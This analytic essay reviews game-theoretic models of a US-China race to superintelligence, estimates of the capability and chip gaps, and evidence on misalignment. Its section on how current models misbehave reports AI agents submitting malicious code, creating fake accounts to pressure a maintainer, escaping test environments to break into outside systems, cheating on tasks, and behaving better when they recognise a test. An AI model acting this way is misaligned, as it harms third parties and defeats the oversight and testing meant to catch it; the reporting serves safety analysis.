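*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. In the AI version, each country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

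Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this view:

1. It is feasible to build AGI, or something comparably powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or is likely to.

None of the four is about alignment. Advocates of racing often add that researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development would also slow alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.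 And even perfectly aligned AI could provoke a preventive war or help a dictator.

They use these arguments to revise the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
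| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change what either country should do. Each country still scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and a slight lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. They correctly say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but a nervous government would probably race anyway, since racing leaves it no worse off if its rival holds back and protects it if its rival races.

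A government has a positive reason to hold back only if cooperation is worth more to it than racing alone. Each country then prefers to match what the other does. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman had already described the race this way, and the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the more common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

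One could reach a trust dilemma with fewer assumptions. At the step where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a mutual race more dangerous, they leave the payoff for racing alone unchanged, although a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. If that danger were great enough, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint, even if winning brought dominance.

A mutual race might be even worse than losing, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise in a footnote and set aside. Suppose a mutual race is worth −1. If the other payoffs are those in the case for racing, each country wants to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government then gains by convincing its rival that it will never back down, for example by announcing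 a huge national project. If the other payoffs are those in the last row, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither country has to trust the other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country's own decision to race can persuade its rival that racing is necessary.

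### How bad a loss of control has to be

Because only the order of those payoffs matters, they can't show how much danger is enough to change a government's choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate this for two countries that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Their model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far the leader is ahead. It is zero when the countries are level.
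- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and coming second safely is worth $1-W$.
- The cost of losing control, $C$, falls on both countries, whichever one built the system. It can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is low, the more capable country almost always wins.
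- Safety when racing, $s$, is the chance that a winner who raced stays in control. A winner who paused always does.

Roussel and colleagues set $s$ at 0.85, which gives a racing winner a 15% chance of catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary, so the 15% figure is partly a judgement.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. If only one country races, it gains $1-s$ in capability relative to the other, as if it had moved 0.15 further ahead. Racing therefore improves a country's chance of winning but makes its victory less safe.

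For each country, let $q$ be the chance that its rival wins when both make the same choice. A country will join a rival's pause if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1,$$

and it will pause even while its rival races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)q - 1.$$

The leader has a smaller $q$ than the laggard, so both of its thresholds are lower.

Roussel and colleagues plot curves for the case where the winner takes everything ($W=1$), with $s=0.85$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The numbers below are calculated from their formulas.

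| | Either country, no gap | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both do the same | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| If it races and its rival pauses | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| If it pauses and its rival races | 18% | 62% | 3% |
| Joins a rival's pause when $C$ is at least | 1.59 | 0 | 3.56 |
| Pauses while its rival races when $C$ is at least | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

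When the countries are level and $C$ is below 1.59, both race, in a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When $C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. When $C$ is above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

With a gap of 0.2, both still race if $C$ is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a world called Subversion. Above 3.56, both pause. The laggard would still race if the leader did, but it pauses because it knows the leader will pause regardless.

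A lead therefore makes restraint easier for the leader and harder for the laggard. If the leader pauses, it still wins 62% of the time even if the laggard races. The laggard has a 38% chance if it races but only 12% if it pauses too. For both to pause, $C$ therefore has to be more than twice as high as when the countries are level. But if $C$ is 5, level countries will pause only if they trust each other, while unequal countries will pause without that trust.

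The leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe even if the laggard keeps racing. If both race, the chance is 15%. If only the laggard races, catastrophe requires it to win and then lose control, which has a probability of about $0.38 \times 0.15$, or 5.7%.

### What the cost means

$C$ measures how much worse extinction is than defeat. With $W=1$, a safe win is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a loss of control is worth $-C$. An American official who thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction has a $C$ of zero, and will race if the countries are level. A $C$ of 1.59 means that defeat is about 39% as bad as extinction, measured by how far each falls short of a safe win. At 8.86, defeat is about 10% as bad. So a value judgement about which officials disagree could determine whether two level countries race, pause, or do one or the other depending on trust.

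If coming second were worth 0.3 instead of nothing ($W=0.7$), the thresholds for level countries would fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.81 and 5.9. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 while keeping $W$ at 1 would lower them to 0.76 and 2.2, because a country that races would be less sure to win. So a government that is very confident about how to build superintelligence has more reason to race than one that isn't.

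Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But much of this evidence suggests that people think a catastrophe is *more likely*, which lowers $s$ in the model instead of raising $C$.

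Lowering $s$ has a mixed effect. If the risk from racing doubles to 30%, level countries will join each other's pause once $C$ reaches 0.58, but neither will pause alone until $C$ reaches about 21. This is because $1-s$ represents both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a more reckless rival is also faster, and a country that pauses alone is more likely to lose. If the danger doubled without making anyone faster, the thresholds would drop to about 0.3 and 3.1. The effect of growing alarm therefore depends on whether people think dangerous methods are also faster.

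The pause in this model also differs from the halt that MIRI wants. Both countries keep developing superintelligence, one of them wins, and the winner is perfectly safe. Pausing lowers a country's capability by 0.15 and has no other downside. Such a pause is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of taking six extra months for alignment, but a halt lasting decades would delay the benefits for everyone and might end before anyone had solved alignment.

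The model also leaves out inspectors and saboteurs. Roussel and colleagues set verification aside because they are asking whether a moratorium would be in each country's interest, and they treat whether anyone could enforce it as a separate question. They assume that the competition ends when one country succeeds. In practice, a safe American superintelligence might not stop China from building an unsafe one a year later.

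### When countries can change their minds

Governments make decisions about AI repeatedly, and this affects whether they can cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), first models countries making a single choice, then choosing over many rounds.

In the single choice, each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the added risk. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

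$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, for an expected gain of $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate, but if it is 3, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to.

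In the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however great the potential harm, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm to both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a country that pauses alone may still win, and the world is safe if it wins. Fear of catastrophe can therefore justify pausing alone in their model but not in the RAND model.

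Abraham and colleagues then suppose that AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and that countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual caution is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < R,$$

where $p$ is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, and $R$ is how much more a country earns in the meantime by being cautious than by accelerating alone.

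With the numbers above and a cost of 1, the term in brackets is 1.4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the payoff from caution has to be 0.16 higher than the payoff from accelerating. The required difference rises to 1.4 if the chance is 50% and to 12.6 if it is 90%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

This conclusion assumes that caution has the higher payoff until AGI arrives, but accelerating may well have a higher one, since companies make money by releasing better models sooner. Suppose accelerating yields 0.2 more per round and catastrophe is a loss of 3, which makes the bracket −0.6. Mutual caution is then stable only if AGI has *more* than a 25% chance of arriving each round. If AGI is further away, short-term profits outweigh the distant danger. A short timeline can therefore make cooperation easier between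 governments that already fear AGI, and harder between governments that mainly want to win.

If governments can respond to each other, they can also cooperate by each holding back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This threat can keep both cautious if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both are better off in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. But it works only if each country can see what the other is doing and can respond before AGI arrives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a later set of RAND games, also suggests that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

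### The last-minute breakout

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) covers the end of the race, when both countries are nearly ready to deploy AGI. Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries would start racing, whereas Tan assumes they already are and finds that, in that case, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy.

Suppose a country can spend $I$ to deploy an AGI worth $V$, which is aligned with probability $\pi$. If it isn't aligned, both countries lose $D$. In the simplest version the follower gets nothing from an aligned AGI but still suffers if an unaligned one gets loose. Deploying first is better than following if

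$$\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I > -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, appears on both sides and cancels, so a country deploys once $V$ exceeds $I/\pi$. But deploying first has a positive expected value only if $V$ exceeds $[I+(1-\pi)D]/\pi$. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where countries deploy even though they expect a net loss.

If deploying costs 10, alignment has an 80% chance of success and a catastrophe costs 100, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone wait longer to deploy, but it makes deploying an expected loss over a much wider range. Tan therefore expects that even a serious AI accident would do little by itself to slow the race.

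This result depends on comparing two options, deploying now or letting the rival deploy now with the same chance of disaster. If both governments could wait, they would have more time for safety research, $\pi$ would rise and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan's argument is convincing for a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it doesn't show that governments would ignore the danger when deployment is still years away.

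Tan accepts that inspections can help at that earlier stage. If inspectors confirm that a rival is far from deploying, the leader can take its time over safety without fear of being overtaken. Near the end, however, the laggard may learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

To prevent this, Tan would combine inspections with a promise to share the benefits. In the example with a catastrophe costing 100, giving the follower 40% of AGI's value would remove the suicide region. If a catastrophe cost 1,000, the share would have to be about 49%. Tan would also require developers to deposit large sums before deployment and forfeit them if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Neither remedy works unless countries trust the winner to keep its promises and pay its penalties.

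### Aschenbrenner's lead

The model of Roussel and colleagues can represent Aschenbrenner's case quite well. If racing saves the six months he would spend on alignment, the speed gain of 0.15 corresponds to six months and a gap of 0.2 to an eight-month lead. A country that is two months ahead will pause alone if $C$ is at least 6.4. If it is a year ahead, it will pause even if $C$ is zero, because pausing gives it about an 82% chance of winning, while racing gives it an 81% chance of winning safely.

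This supports his claim that a country needs a comfortable lead before it can be careful, and his doubts about an early treaty. If the United States is two years ahead, China will join a pause only if $C$ reaches about 4.2, compared with 1.59 if they are level. But the model gives the United States its lead without a crash programme that might start a war, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman emphasise. The grid also gives a reason not to start such a project too early, since it could provoke an arms race without producing the lead.

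### Amodei's offer to share

The grid has no separate place for the democratic entente. It resembles strategic advantage abroad and cooperative development at home.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, chip controls widen the gap and an offer to share AI's benefits reduces $W$. With a gap of 0.2, the coalition could bring China's threshold for joining a pause back down to 1.59 by making second place worth about 43% of a win. Sharing could therefore undo some of the harm a lead does to cooperation. But the offer hardly reduces $W$ for the Chinese Communist Party if the party thinks it would lose power by meeting Amodei's conditions.

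In Tan's model, a country that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a country that rates its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 60% gains 20 by deploying first, twice the cost of deployment in the earlier example. It would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep the rival from deploying one it considers more dangerous. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason becomes. Amodei wants the coalition to use its lead to be cautious, but if that lead ran out, his belief that democracies would be more careful could become a reason to hurry.

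### Where sabotage would fit

The grid and all three games leave out deterrence by sabotage. One could add it to the RAND model by assuming that a rival's attack may make an accelerating country's project fail. In the example with a shared cost of 1, the cautious country has a 20% chance of coming first, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears if that chance rises above 37.5%. If successful sabotage guarantees that the cautious country comes first, it has to succeed only about 22% of the time to reach that threshold.

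This is far below the 90% or more that sabotage might need under the earlier objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. They assumed a country that gives in to a threat loses its project, but in the RAND game, a country that holds back stays in the race, with an even chance of winning if its rival also holds back. So MAIM may be much easier to maintain if it only limits how fast each side goes. The calculation leaves out the risk that an attack starts a war, and it requires the country making the threat to be holding back too.

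Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count MAIM as racing, since it slows both sides. Like its proponents, they think it could provide only a limited time for cooperation. It also requires leaders on every side to believe that they will face an attack if they go too far, and some leaders may not understand the threat. They also worry that governments might respond to the standoff by training AI systems to outmanoeuvre a hostile power, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power themselves. They leave open whether governments should try MAIM.

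### Two kinds of halt

Someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence because of a moderate risk is likely to be in the Trust world. If the countries are level and $C$ is between 1.59 and 8.86, each would keep a pause if it expected the other to do so. The model leaves out verification, but verification would help most in this range, because each government would only need evidence of what the other is doing and wouldn't have to change what it wants. If $C$ is below 1.59, inspectors would mostly find cheating.

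Yudkowsky and Soares believe that racing almost never ends safely, so for them $s$ is close to zero. If $s$ is exactly zero, a country should pause whatever its rival does, at any value of $C$. But if a racing winner has even a 1% chance of staying in control, evenly matched countries will pause alone only when $C$ reaches about 100. A rival this reckless is so fast that a country that pauses alone has almost no chance of winning, while one that races has a 0.5% chance of a safe win. Below 100, the advantage of racing is worth at most that 0.5% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably set $C$ above 100 for extinction anyway. If both countries shared their view, a mutual pause would be stable however low $C$ was.

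The repeated game in the RAND report comes closer to the decades-long halt that MIRI proposes, because countries have to keep deciding whether to comply. Abraham and colleagues still assume that someone eventually builds AGI and that normal development adds no danger. They also keep the chance of AGI arriving in each round constant, but in a real halt it would rise as algorithms improved. A threat to resume racing might deter cheating in the first year but not in the twentieth, if by then a secret project could finish before anyone noticed it.

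## What the evidence says about the disputed premises

The models take their most important numbers as given: how far ahead the leader is, what winning is worth, how likely a developer is to lose control, and how a rival will respond. Researchers can measure the size of the lead fairly well. Their evidence on the other three comes from surveys, accidents and the public behaviour of governments, which leave much more room for disagreement.

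### How far ahead American models are

The usual way to estimate the American lead is to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed open-weight and closed models on one scale of test results. For each open model, he found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and it grows by a day every day until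 somebody releases a better open model.

Other researchers have looked at particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both test hacking. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, also tracks general capability.

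| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General test scores on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking, using a newer Chinese model | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
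| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is longest on the private tests. Developers can train a model on public test questions but not on private ones, so public tests may make Chinese models look closer than they are. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released, which could shift the gap in either direction.

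These figures show how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. The time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level is the same only if both improve at the same speed. According to Mozilla, closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, but the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At that rate, open models would reach the closed models' present level in about three months, although they are 4.4 months behind by the usual measure.

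All these figures are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the democracies to have by 2028. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months. If the coalition wanted to stay at least six months ahead, even a nine-month lead would leave it only three months for safety.

### Why the gap in chips is so much larger

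China is much further behind in chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images to identify the rooftop cooling units, and worked out how much power the computers below could draw without overheating. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested some of these buildings were already running.

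Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened to estimate that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Most of Horinger's chips are Huawei 910Cs. Huawei had sold 907,000 of these by the end of March 2026, and together they would have about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

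In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so its total output of computing power is roughly 4% of Nvidia's. They think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. The Hudson Institute, which wants strict export controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

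China has more computing power than its own factories could supply because it has also obtained Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, about five times Horinger's power capacity. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one.

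A ninefold gap in chips is compatible with a gap of a few months in models because the frontier moves so fast. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind leading models grows about threefold a year, and Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together they multiply the leader's effective computing power by 18 each year. A rival that uses the same methods with $k$ times less computing power is therefore where the leader was

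$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 18}$$

years ago. If $k$ is 9, this is about nine months. But American companies split their chips among several competing laboratories. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. If $k$ is 3.5, the Chinese laboratory should be about five months behind, close to most of the measured gaps.

Both growth rates are rough estimates. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's recent models makes it plausible that training runs have stopped getting larger. If so, only the sixfold gain from algorithms remains, and the same handicap amounts to about eight months.

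A laboratory also needs only enough chips for a competitive training run, however many its rivals own. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China had enough to match leading American runs, which used about 100,000 chips. It warned that a single frontier model might need millions by 2030, which would make China's shortage matter much more.

### What distillation explains

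In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that, according to an unnamed American official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

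The calculation above gives some support to the second view, since it produces a gap of five to eight months without any distillation. But it assumes that Chinese laboratories know the same methods as American ones, which they may have learned partly by copying. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is another reason to think chips aren't the only factor. Export controls don't keep chips from Amazon, but Raschka found Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

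Better evidence may arrive in 2027. In November, Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). If the gap hardly changes over the next year, Chinese researchers needed less help than American officials believed. If it grows well beyond nine months, Amodei's case for tighter controls will look much stronger.

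Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks chips matter more than the present lead in models. Like Anthropic, he expects chips to become more important as AI takes over AI research. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. An American laboratory with that advantage could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He concludes that the United States can take part in coordinated pacing without falling behind.

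If the American laboratory went at full speed instead, its lead would grow by 0.9 months every month, and a four-month lead would reach a year in about nine months. But American laboratories have had more chips for years, and their measured lead has stayed at a few months. Either the extra chips have only just begun to make American laboratories faster, or Chinese laboratories copy the results about as quickly as American ones produce them. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if theft and distillation can remove it overnight, and wants laboratories to use a slower pace to improve security.

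China's shortage of chips supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's strategies more than the state of its models does. The United States has the means to build a long lead but doesn't have one yet, and without one, neither man's plan leaves much time for safety. The small gap between American and Chinese models also supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether anyone would need to sabotage the leader, at least until having more chips makes research much faster.

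### What a lead would buy

No country has used a lead in AI to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, so the evidence on this premise is indirect. Some of it favours Aschenbrenner, whose Gulf War comparison holds only if AI makes military research at least ten times as fast. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the AI experts gave at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But they were predicting the pace of technology in general, and few of them are likely to have experience in weapons production.

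James Fearon doubts that faster research would let anyone escape nuclear deterrence. He makes his case in *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, a chapter in RAND's 2025 volume *The Artificial Intelligence Race and International Security*. As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find submarines and mobile missile launchers or to build a leak-proof missile defence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Brilliant designs also have to get through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues add, citing the strategist James Johnson, that AGI might in some respects make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

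Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people couldn't have imagined viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

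A Chinese general who can't rule out losing the country's deterrent has reason to worry, but an American president who wants to rely on superintelligence to remove that deterrent needs to know that it will work. This uncertainty therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's case, which depends on winning with superintelligence, more than it weakens MAIM, which depends on fear of a rival's.

Governments might also act on a mistaken belief about who is ahead. Spies can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, or both governments might expect to win. Fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire even if no such strike could succeed.

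### Weaknesses that AI has found in software and cryptography

Hacking offers the most concrete evidence about military advantage, because AI systems already do it well. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix appears in its public code before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack anyone who hasn't updated. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave this task to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

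So many serious flaws were found that autumn that people began to talk about "Black October". Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that cybersecurity teams were under strain, but that a lot of people and money were going into repairs.

These events show that AI has made some attacks cheap, but not that the leader keeps the ability to itself, since Lee's experiment used a free Chinese model. The experiment also started from published fixes, which pointed to the flaws. Attackers would have no such clues for a secret military network. A superhuman hacker might not need them, but breaking into a browser is poor evidence of that.

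The cryptographic weaknesses are closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and withheld their methods. A government that kept such a discovery secret might be able to read or forge messages its rivals believed were safe.

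But two companies made these discoveries separately, so a third developer might repeat them before long. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Rivals who hear about a weakness can move to better cryptography, though anything they sent earlier may remain exposed. Such an advantage could be very valuable for a year or two without putting any missile submarines at risk.

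### How current models misbehave

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards switched off and internet access allowed. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

Its researchers later replayed the scenario and described the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, but when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This suggests that the alignment failure didn't come from ignorance of what people object to. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear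 outside a test.

Parrack lists other incidents from that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and used a German software wiki as a message board. They also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app run by the Australian state of New South Wales. By the time he wrote, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity.

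The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), by the security company Gray Swan, is a more systematic comparison of how often AI agents cheat, covering 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Two models from the same company can differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers build and train a system. That supports Amodei's view that extra care would help. But even the best result isn't very reassuring for systems that companies run millions of times, because an agent that cheated in 0.8% of independent runs would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs.

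### What this means for superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues explain why developers can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Training rewards a model for what it does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that has learned to behave well under observation can get the same scores.

Models that recognise a test tend to behave, so good test results can be weaker evidence than bad ones about whether today's alignment methods will work on a superintelligence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives the methods a 50% chance of working. Suppose also that today's models have a 90% chance of doing well in tests if the methods will work, and a 70% chance if they won't. Good results should then raise this person's confidence in the methods only to 56%, while bad results should lower it to 25%.

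Misbehaviour still doesn't settle the question. Developers caught these failures and can train against them, and future methods may work better. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may have no wider goals. But training that punishes visible cheating could teach a model to cheat less visibly. MIRI worries most about a system so capable that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure, and nobody can safely observe that case in advance.

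Experts are similarly divided. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. People might notice such a system and stop it, so this figure isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either way about whether misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss misalignment as purely theoretical, but they give little idea of whether solving it would take six months or thirty years.

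The evidence is therefore strong enough to support the Statement on Superintelligence, which needs only a substantial chance of disaster, but too weak to support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. It is also too weak to show that Aschenbrenner's six months would be enough, since the institute's results suggest that a falling rate of attacks might not be a reliable sign that developers have finished their safety work.

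Parrack writes that the accidents also set OpenAI back by weeks to months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that takes more risks also moves faster, which may be true on a short timeline. But if carelessness keeps causing delays like these, racing speeds up development less than its supporters expect, and a country gives up less by going more slowly.

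### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't publicly talk or act as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation and may exaggerate the threat.

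The behaviour of Chinese companies and officials fits this reading fairly well. Moonshot gave away the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model was only about two months behind the frontier. If the Chinese state had regarded the model as a step towards a decisive weapon, it would probably have stopped the release. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the company got round both American export controls and Chinese import controls to obtain the chips. If Beijing wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, it would hardly make it difficult for one of its best laboratories to buy the best chips. It seems to care more about creating demand for Chinese chips.

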